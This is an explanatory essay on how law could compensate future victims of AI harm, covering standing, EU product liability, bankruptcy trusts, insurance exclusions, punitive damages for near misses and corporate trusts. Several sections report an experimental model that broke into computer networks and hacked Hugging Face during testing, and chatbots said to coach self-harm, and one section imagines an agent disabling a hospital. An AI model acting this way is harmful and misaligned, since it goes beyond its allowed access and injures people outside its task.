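Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), someone at risk of harm may ask for a court order to prevent it if the risk is imminent and substantial, but may not claim damages until the harm occurs or the risk itself causes another injury. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 claim damages but rejected the claims of the other 6,332, because their files had never left the company.

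The girl therefore can't win damages in federal court today for a higher chance of illness. By 2041 standing will no longer be a problem, and courts have already shown some willingness to hear cases about harm from AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the maker of the chatbot Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and treated defects in the app as covered by product liability law. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict.

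Most states pause the deadline for suing until a child turns 18, but a statute of repose may run out anyway. The girl will also have to show that the chatbot, rather than something else in her childhood, made her ill. The company's servers recorded every conversation, so if it still has the records, she may have better evidence of exposure than an asbestos worker.

The boy born in 2045 can't sue now in his own name, and no American court is likely to accept a guardian for him. If he sues as an adult, he may also face the non-identity problem.

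State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. A state can let people sue over a risk, though most states also require some injury.

### Medical monitoring

The main exception in the states is medical monitoring, in which the defendant pays for tests that might catch a disease early. The Supreme Court refused Michael Buckley a lump sum for such tests, but California's highest court allowed medical monitoring claims in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a case about families whose well water contained industrial chemicals. The California court told judges to consider how much exposure there was, how toxic the chemicals were, how much the risk had increased, how serious the disease would be, and whether early detection would help.

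The girl would have trouble with almost all of these. Courts developed the remedy for toxic substances, and Vermont's 2022 statute covers only those released by large facilities. No study has established how many hours with a chatbot raise the risk of any particular illness. Early detection is her strongest point. A psychologist can test a child now and again in five years, much as the retired football players received a baseline examination, and many mental health problems respond to early treatment. For the man in the hospital, there is nothing to monitor.

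### What attorneys general can ask for

State attorneys general can act before anyone falls ill. Consumer protection laws generally let them sue over a deceptive or unfair practice, often without proving that it hurt a particular customer. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in their own state courts.

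The states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves, and that the company misled the public about its safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the suits also concern AI models that hacked into other companies. Idaho's complaint describes "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and is reviewing what it calls "misaligned models".

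The states mostly want remedies concerning the product people already use, including changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. But according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the suits also ask for limits on developing self-improving AI models unless the models can be shown to align with human values. Such an order could protect the man in the hospital, who could not bring a case himself.

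Such an order would also be hard to win. Judges in consumer cases usually order a company to stop a deceptive practice, but this order would cover research that has not yet become a product. The judge would have to decide when a model is aligned, which AI researchers can't reliably do. In Juliana, the climate case brought by young Americans, the judges refused to supervise national energy policy. An order against one company's research would be narrower, but it would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

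Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state's complaint includes product liability and negligence claims. The alleged harms include cognitive decline among minors, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Of the harms reported from the state suits, this is the closest to a latent injury, because the full effect might not show until the children grow up.

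Winning these cases might not get the girl any money in 2041, because civil penalties usually go to the state. The 1998 tobacco settlement promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years but paid nothing to individual smokers, who kept their right to sue. Safer products are more useful to future victims. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending claims by nearly every state. Those measures can help children who have not yet opened an account.

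### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It explicitly covers software and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, whether customers install the software or use it online. The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) extended it to products released on that day.

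The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and private data. Victims have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the party responsible. Their right to compensation also ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if a latent personal injury kept them from suing within ten. A substantial modification, such as a major software update, restarts the ten- or 25-year period for the modified product.

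| Harm from a product released in January 2027 | Right ends | Can the victim sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent illness, diagnosed in 2041 | January 2052 | Yes, within three years of learning the cause |
| Latent illness, diagnosed in 2055 | January 2052 | No |
| Sudden accident in 2040 | January 2037 | No, unless a modification restarted the clock |

Under the third row, a bystander hurt in 2040 by a system from 2027 loses the claim in 2037, before the accident happens, because the injury was not latent. Someone born in 2040 may have a similar problem, because she did not exist in time to sue by 2037 and the text makes an exception only for latent injuries.

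A 25-year period would also have been too short for Hans Moor, the Swiss engineering worker. Even if the last asbestos he inhaled had reached the market in 1978, the period would have ended in 2003, a year before his diagnosis.

The directive doesn't cover products already on sale, which remain under the 1985 rules. Those rules set a ten-year limit with no exception for latent injuries, and it was never clear that they covered software. If a chatbot released in early 2026 harms the girl, her right to claim under them ends in 2036, five years before her diagnosis. If she switches to a model released in 2027 and that one harms her, she has until 2052. Because she used both, her lawyers might have to prove which version made her ill. National negligence laws may give her another claim.

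#### Proving the defect

The directive makes cases easier to prove. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If a case is excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. One example of such difficulty in the directive's introduction is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

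Under the directive, companies are still not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, a defense that matters especially for latent harms. A similar gap in knowledge helped Agent Orange's makers. But the relevant knowledge includes what becomes known while the manufacturer still controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that releases a chatbot in 2027 and runs it on its own servers until 2035 can't rely only on what scientists knew in 2027.

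It is also unclear how the directive applies to a chatbot's words. An AI system is a product, but information is not, so a publisher isn't liable under these rules for the contents of an e-book. A company might argue that its chatbot's harmful advice is information. But according to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior and that behavior causes harm.

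#### Harm before release

A company is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, meaning used it commercially in the EU. This defense may cover accidents during testing. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Iowa and 14 other states demanded an explanation from OpenAI.

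If a model under test in California entered a European hospital's network in the same way and a patient died, the developer could argue that it had never released the model in Europe. That argument would be weaker for a company that was using the model for its own work at a European office, because the directive also covers people who develop products for their own use. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, which compensates only human beings. American strict product liability also generally depends on a sale or distribution, so if the patient's family sued under American law, they would probably have to prove negligence.

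This gap remained open after the European Commission formally withdrew a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, on October 6, 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). The directive would have eased the burden of proof in European suits over carelessness. In October 2026, Jahangir linked renewed calls for such a law to recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Stanciuc reported that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing the rules back (2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

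#### National laws

The directive takes full effect only through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by December 9, 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, the first full revision of its product liability rules since 1989 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

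If a state misses the deadline, a victim generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay.

Countries can also differ on whether to allow the defense that a defect was unknowable. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it for all products except genetically engineered ones. Two people with the same latent illness from the same chatbot could therefore get different results in Finnish and German courts.

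### If the AI company goes bankrupt

If a company is bankrupt by the time people fall ill, the EU's product liability directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to. In the United States, section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code covers only asbestos. A judge in an AI bankruptcy could still appoint a future claims representative, as the judge did in the Piper Aircraft bankruptcy, but the protections of section 524(g) would not apply.

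Under the Piper test, the girl would probably have a claim in the bankruptcy because she used the product beforehand. The bankruptcy could then cancel her right to sue the company before she became ill. The man and the boy would have no claims in the bankruptcy, so they could try to sue any buyer of the business.

*Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) limits how far a bankruptcy settlement can protect anyone other than the bankrupt company from lawsuits by future victims. The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had taken about $11 billion out of the company. They offered its creditors up to $6 billion in return for an order ending opioid lawsuits against them, including suits by people who had not agreed to the deal. The Supreme Court rejected the deal by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Congress had authorized such orders only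 in asbestos cases.

The ruling protects future victims of AI because a judge can't cancel their claims against a failed developer's investors, executives or business partners without the victims' consent, and people who don't yet know they are victims can't consent. But the investors, executives and partners have less reason to contribute to a fund if future victims can still sue them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the ruling would cost opioid victims money. However, Purdue's later plan was worth about $7.4 billion and let people who refused it sue the Sacklers, so the ruling did not reduce the offer in that case.

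That outcome depended on having a rich family to sue. Without one, victims would have to rely on the failed company's assets, and an AI developer may have few left. Manville could fund its trust from factories that kept producing for decades. An AI company's main assets are its staff, who can leave, and its models, which soon become outdated.

### Insurers step back

Insurers have often paid when the company responsible could not. Fibreboard's policies from the 1950s covered illnesses that appeared decades later, and a similar policy for 2026 could cover harm from AI that begins that year but doesn't appear until 2041.

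Some insurers, remembering asbestos, are excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

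Businesses can still buy special cover for AI failures from other insurers, but much specialist insurance pays only for claims made while the policy is in force. A 2026 policy of that kind would not cover the girl's claim in 2041. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions before the European rules start and their liability grows.

### Making developers pay for near misses

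Ordinary damages do little to discourage the worst disasters. If an AI system causes more harm than its developer can pay for, the developer loses only what it has, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no courts left to award damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, uses the term "uninsurable risks" for harms too large for any company or insurer to cover. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident shows a developer was taking such a risk, the victim should receive punitive damages that reflect it.

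Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion.

- The expected harm is $100 million, which is $1 trillion divided by 10,000.
- The developer's expected payment is $10 million, which is $100 billion divided by 10,000.
- The remaining $90 million of expected harm costs the developer nothing.

If the same fault is likely to cause nine smaller accidents, a court can add $10 million in punitive damages to each. The developer then expects to pay for the whole risk, so it has a reason to spend up to $100 million to prevent it. Weil also suggests strict liability for dangerous AI and compulsory insurance for developers.

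The proposal satisfies the rule on standing because the plaintiff is the victim of the small accident, who has a real injury. The case makes the developer take account of the man in the hospital and the boy born in 2045, though neither is in court. Hugging Face could in principle be such a plaintiff. The money would go to the plaintiff, so later victims would gain only if developers became more careful. Georgia takes 75 percent of punitive damages in product liability cases, and a similar rule could send the money to a fund for later victims.

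#### Objections

Someone has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Even with years of medical data on asbestos, Manville's experts underestimated its claims many times over. In the example above, a jury that believed the chance was one in 1,000 would award $100 million per accident instead of $10 million. Supporters can reply that the law currently prices the uninsurable part of the risk at zero, which is wrong if there is any risk.

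The method also works only if the small accidents come first and share a cause with the large one. A chatbot giving a customer a wrong refund is little evidence of whether a more capable system could help someone make a biological weapon. If a dangerous system causes no accidents before the disaster, its developer pays nothing in advance. Developers would also have a reason to hide near misses or settle them quietly, unless they had to report them.

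American law would have to change too. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would award them for creating the risk. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. The best precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme might have caused. But that potential harm arose in one commercial dispute and was far more limited than a risk to millions of strangers.

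Compulsory insurance would avoid the problem with juries, because insurers would set the price in advance. But insurers that exclude AI today might refuse to offer the cover, and the requirement would then amount to a ban. A ban may be right for a system nobody can insure, but legislators should decide that openly.

### Bills on AI liability in the United States

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers over defective design or missing warnings, and developers could not use contracts to escape liability. The bill would help the girl more than the man, because product liability works best for released products.

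Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead make developers immune from many suits over mistakes that happen when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers published information about how the systems work. A patient would then have to sue the doctor. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

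Rhode Island senators introduced a bill in 2025 that is closer to Weil's ideas. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model. The bill fits the case of the man in the hospital because he did not choose the agent or agree to its terms. But he could be compensated only after he was injured, and only if the developer had the money to pay.

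Federal law could also remove claims that states now allow. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), Congress has not overridden state AI laws, but proposals to do so focus on AI development. Depending on its wording, a federal AI statute could block claims by people who are not yet ill, as federal labeling rules did for many Roundup users.

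## What the cases share, and what a representative for AI's future victims would need

In six of the eight cases, the representatives bargained over money after a company had sold its product. Only the commissioners and the people suing for the unborn tried to change a decision while doing so could still prevent harm.

| Case | Spoke for | Who chose the representative | Before or after the harmful decision | Source of money | Result |
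|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns-Manville | Exposed future victims | The judge | After | The company and its insurers | A trust that now pays about 5% of a claim's value |
| Piper Aircraft | Mostly future victims without contact, and the unborn | The judge, at the company's request | After | The sale of the company | No claim in the bankruptcy, but a trust anyway |
| Amchem and Fibreboard | Exposed future victims | The lawyers who negotiated; in Fibreboard the judge added a guardian | After | Manufacturers and insurers | The Supreme Court rejected both |
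| Agent Orange | Exposed veterans | Lawyers for veterans who were already ill | After | Seven manufacturers | The fund closed in 1997; two veterans later sued and lost |
| Imerys Talc | Exposed future victims | The company, with the judge's approval | After | The company and its insurers | A stricter standard for representatives; no trust after three years |
| Roundup | Exposed future victims | The lawyers who negotiated, with the judge's approval | After, though some sales continue | Monsanto | Approved in November 2026, but open to appeal |
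| Commissioners | Mostly the unborn | Parliaments or ministers | Before | None for victims | One closed, one lost its independence, one survives as an adviser |
| Lawsuits for the unborn | The unborn, through living plaintiffs | The plaintiffs | Before most of the harm | None for victims | Germany tightened its climate law; American courts dismissed Juliana |

### What helped future victims

Bargaining only over money made sense for Manville's workers, who had already inhaled the dust. In other cases, some harm was still preventable. At least 50,000 Piper aircraft were flying when the court appointed David Epstein to pursue claims for money, and inspections or repairs might have prevented some crashes. Monsanto still sells glyphosate to farmers, and the Roundup settlement doesn't stop it.

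Future victims were heard mainly when a company or a buyer wanted to dispose of their claims. The Welsh commissioner's right to be heard does not depend on such an interest, but public bodies can reject the commissioner's advice.

The power to refuse a deal seems to have mattered more than the choice of representative. Retired football players and Roundup users got better terms after judges rejected earlier deals, while the Justice Department's objections to companies' nominees changed none of the appointments.

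Except in Piper's case, forecasts were mostly too low, and lump-sum funds ran short or closed early. Future victims fared better when a solvent payer had promised to keep paying, as the NFL and the Department of Veterans Affairs did, or when they could still sue a solvent company, as buyers of used GM cars could.

### A representative when an AI company settles or fails

Judges already know how to appoint a future claims representative, so this design would be the easiest to introduce for AI. It mainly serves exposed future victims, such as the girl who talks to a chatbot every evening. Suppose the chatbot's maker settles with all its users in 2028, when she is eleven. Thirteen years before her diagnosis, her parents would have to decide whether she should stay in the class. A lawyer who worked only for users who are still healthy could insist that awards rise with inflation, that the fund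 stay open into the 2050s, and that she can leave the class after her diagnosis with all her rights intact.

The man who dies in 2030 and the boy born in 2045 would get little from this, because a trust would include them only if a buyer wanted protection from their lawsuits.

The most likely failure is the one at Manville, where the fund depended on a forecast that was far too low. A representative whom the company prefers has less reason to challenge such a forecast. Francus thinks bankruptcy judges could stop deferring to the company's choice without waiting for Congress. His other proposal, a flat fee for working out future victims' share of the claims, would be harder to apply to AI, because the representative would have to estimate how many healthy users will fall ill with no history to go on.

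Tung notes that the National Bankruptcy Review Commission, a panel that advised Congress in the 1990s, recommended a procedure like the asbestos one for every kind of mass injury. Extending section 524(g) to AI would give the girl the same assurance asbestos victims have, that the trust will treat present and future claims alike.

It would also create a new conflict of interest. The trust could end up controlling the company, and Tung argues that future victims may deserve majority ownership because the company owes them the most. Manville had stopped making asbestos products by the time the trust held its shares. An AI company would probably still be selling models, so the victims' trust could profit from releasing a new model that harms other people.

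### A public advocate who speaks before release

If a law required developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a powerful model, an advocate for future victims could read the safety tests, file an opinion and receive a written answer with reasons. Most American states have an official who does something similar for electricity customers. When regulators set prices, this consumer advocate can question the utility's witnesses and appeal the decision.

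The Israeli commissioner's right to information and time, and the Welsh commissioner's right to a reply, are parts of the same design.

The advocate could help the man in the hospital and the boy born in 2045, because neither has encountered the product yet and a condition on its release might still protect them. The girl already uses a chatbot, so the advocate could improve only later versions.

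A hearing before a model's release may still come too late. The experimental OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been released. To protect the man from a similar accident, the advocate would have to be heard before a company connects a new model to the internet or uses it internally.

#### Who would appoint the advocate

Neither the developers nor the regulator should choose the advocate, since the advocate has to argue against both. Ministers could cut the advocate's budget, as the Senedd committee feared in Wales.

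A parliament could appoint the advocate from a shortlist drawn up by outside experts, as Israel's Knesset did. The Knesset later closed the office by appointing no successor. To prevent this, the law could let another official, such as the state auditor, fill the post if it stays vacant for 90 days. A charge on AI developers could pay for the office, as charges on utilities pay for many consumer advocates. Parliament could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

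The advocate's powers would involve the same trade-off as a commissioner's, since advice is easy to ignore and a veto takes decisions away from elected politicians. A middle option would be to let the advocate ask a court to cancel any approval the regulator gave without answering the advocate's main objections. The regulator could then approve the model again with better reasons.

#### The cost of delay

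The main objection to such an advocate is that it would slow down useful technology that would also benefit future people. The man who might die in 2030 because an AI agent disables his hospital might instead survive cancer because an AI system detects it in time.

Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 20,000 lives a year, and the advocate delays it by six months. The delay leads to 10,000 deaths that the model would have prevented. If the disaster that the advocate fears would kill a million people, the delay is worth it only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by at least one percentage point, for example from 3 percent to 2 percent. Nobody can measure the probability that precisely, and an advocate for AI's victims has no professional reason to count the 10,000 deaths caused by the delay.

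One answer is that the developer already argues for the benefits, because it wants to sell the model and can afford good lawyers. But a developer cares mostly about benefits it can charge for, and people in 2060 will pay it nothing for a medicine whose patent has expired. So the regulator would have to weigh the benefits itself. A fixed time limit for the victims' advocate to give an opinion would reduce the harm from delay.

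The objection is also stronger for some groups than for others. A patient who is dying in 2027 may not live to receive a treatment that arrives in 2028. A year's delay makes little difference to someone born in 2100, but an irreversible disaster could matter a great deal to them. An advocate who asks for delay may therefore be serving the unborn at the expense of people alive now.

### Trustees inside the company

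Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already has a body with some influence before its models are released. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, whom Anthropic tries to insulate from any financial interest in the company. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. The Trust has no vote on other shareholder matters and no share of the profits.

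Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed the offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion. The Trust's power over the board did not change. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported the day before the announcement that the Trust could still appoint four of the seven directors.

The sale did change the rest of the structure, in that the seven founders now have a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

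#### What the trustees can stop

Shortly before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that the Trust could block important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees therefore act mainly by choosing directors and, as Anthropic puts it, by advising the board and leadership. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that executives let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

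The directors whom the Trust elects could still make a difference. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But in early October one of the Trust's four board seats was empty. The Trust's other three directors made up only half of the board, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

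The trustees' power also has limits that outsiders can't fully see. Loops noted in October that the agreement governing the Trust was not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

OpenAI has a more explicit rule. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Normally, though, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough.

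#### Whom the trustees serve

In principle, trustees who can influence a release could protect all three groups of future victims. But their job is to serve the long-term benefit of humanity, including both the people Claude will help and the people it may harm. The appeals court in the Imerys case required a representative with undivided loyalty to future victims, which the trustees were never meant to have. They resemble the guardian in the Fibreboard case, who represented everyone in the class.

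Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The backgrounds of its four members support his view. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health organization, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who sits on a panel that advises the government on national security.

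The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. Future victims have no part in either choice, just as they have none in bankruptcies where the company picks their representative. One of the five seats is empty, so Anthropic could test a different method by letting an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, fill it.

The law gives future victims little help in holding the directors to their mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its public purpose. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) cites experts who say the company has wide leeway in measuring that benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and in a listed company they need shares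 worth at least $2 million or 2 percent of the total, whichever is less. The girl could not sue on this ground as a victim, but a charity could if it held about 24,100 shares, which would be worth $2 million at the offering price.

#### Whether such a body can use its power

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned four days later. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Fortune reports that safety concerns contributed to the dismissal, but Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that attributed it to a breakdown in trust instead. Whatever their reason, the directors had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out when staff and investors opposed them.

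Some critics worry instead that guardians may be too strong. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 the brand announced it would stop selling in Israeli settlements, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension investments. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board members "couldn't easily be removed" whatever damage they did to Unilever.

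Competition is another limit. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does. If the trustees' directors held back a model, a competitor might release a similar one, and the man in the hospital would be no safer.

### Money set aside before anyone is hurt

None of the three designs guarantees that there will be money when people fall ill. The law could require a company to set some aside in advance, but someone would still have to decide how much. Suppose a product has 10 million users and each injury costs $400,000. The company expects one injury per 10,000 users, so it reserves $400 million, or $40 per user.

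| Actual injury rate | Injuries | Total cost | Share of each claim the reserve can pay | Payment per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | $400 million | 100% | $400,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 | $800 million | 50% | $200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $4 billion | 10% | $40,000 |

If the true rate is one in 1,000 and the fund pays the first 1,000 people in full, the other 9,000 get nothing.

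Careful forecasting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose experts correctly estimate a 90 percent chance of the lowest rate and a 10 percent chance of the highest. The average cost is $760 million. A company that reserves this amount has a 90 percent chance of setting aside almost twice what it needs and a 10 percent chance of being able to pay only 19 cents on the dollar.

Compulsory insurance could improve on this by spreading the cost over many companies. So could a bond, which is money or a guarantee that a company hands over before it starts and gets back if it causes no harm. American coal companies have had to post bonds since 1977 to make sure they restore the land they mine, but some states accepted a large company's own promise instead. When Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding.

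Money for future victims therefore can't depend on how well the company is doing. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its own shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price they were worth about $70 billion. Bilanz reports that the fund may support charities or the company's mission in other ways, but it isn't meant for victims. Even if Anthropic pledged it to them, a disaster that Claude caused would cut the value of the shares just when victims needed the money.

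### How the nuclear industry pays

The American nuclear industry has a better arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed it in 1957, when private insurers offered only $60 million of cover per reactor and companies were reluctant to build without a limit on their liability. This is the cap that the reactor's neighbors challenged in the Duke Power case, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. The money comes in layers:

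1. The owner of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors, about 95 of them, each pay up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly installments of at most about $25 million.
3. Together these layers provide about $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has undertaken to decide what further compensation is needed.

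The scheme treats people with latent injuries better than most of the eight cases did. After an accident that regulators classify as extraordinary, the owners give up several legal defenses, and a victim can sue within three years of discovering the illness and its cause, however long after the accident that is. If total liability may exceed the cap, the fund can pay out no more than 15 percent of the cap until a court approves a plan for sharing the rest. That plan must keep money for illnesses not yet discovered, a rule that Manville's trust lacked.

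A similar pool for AI could pay the girl, the man and the boy, because victims would not have to be identified in advance. It would also give developers a reason to watch each other, since each would pay for the others' accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

The scheme has barely been tested. The insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, far below the cap. A worse accident could exhaust the fund. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima disaster at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the owners don't pay for damage above it, and a cap for AI developers would have the same defect. American reactors need a license to run, so every owner has to join the pool, but an AI developer abroad, or one whose model anyone can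 download and alter, might never pay in.

### Why AI harm is harder to forecast than asbestos disease

Asbestos was a fairly easy case for forecasters, but their predictions were still far off. When Manville filed for bankruptcy, the physician Irving Selikoff had been tracking 17,800 insulation workers since 1967, so researchers knew a good deal about how many would die and of what. But they could not predict how many people with mild illnesses would file claims. Forecasters of AI harm would face the same problem and several others.

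Workers breathed the same material in 1980 as in 1965 when they were exposed to asbestos, but a chatbot may change several times a year. A fifteen-year study of its effects would describe a version that people had long stopped using. Like PFAS, AI also has no signature disease, so researchers would struggle to separate its effects from those of other causes.

A single fault could also cause many injuries. Plane crashes are mostly independent of each other, so Piper's actuaries could rely on averages. Suppose ten AI companies each face the risk from the earlier example, and each pays $760 million into a pool. If the risks are independent, the pool's $7.6 billion is exactly enough to cover one company with the bad outcome, at $4 billion, and nine others at $400 million each. The chance that two or more companies have the bad outcome, leaving the pool short, is about 26 percent. But if all ten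 built their products the same way, one hidden fault could hurt every company's users. The total cost would then be $40 billion, and the pool would cover 19 percent of it, the same share as if each company had saved alone.

Forecasters of AI harm have one advantage, because developers can keep records of how people use their products. Researchers could use those records to compare heavy and light users within a year or two, without waiting decades for death certificates. A law could require developers to share the records with independent actuaries, who would recalculate the reserve every year, and the developer would have to cover any shortfall. Piper's plan had a milder version of this rule. AI developers would probably resist an obligation that grows without limit, because they have to borrow and raise money to build new models, as New Piper did for its planes.
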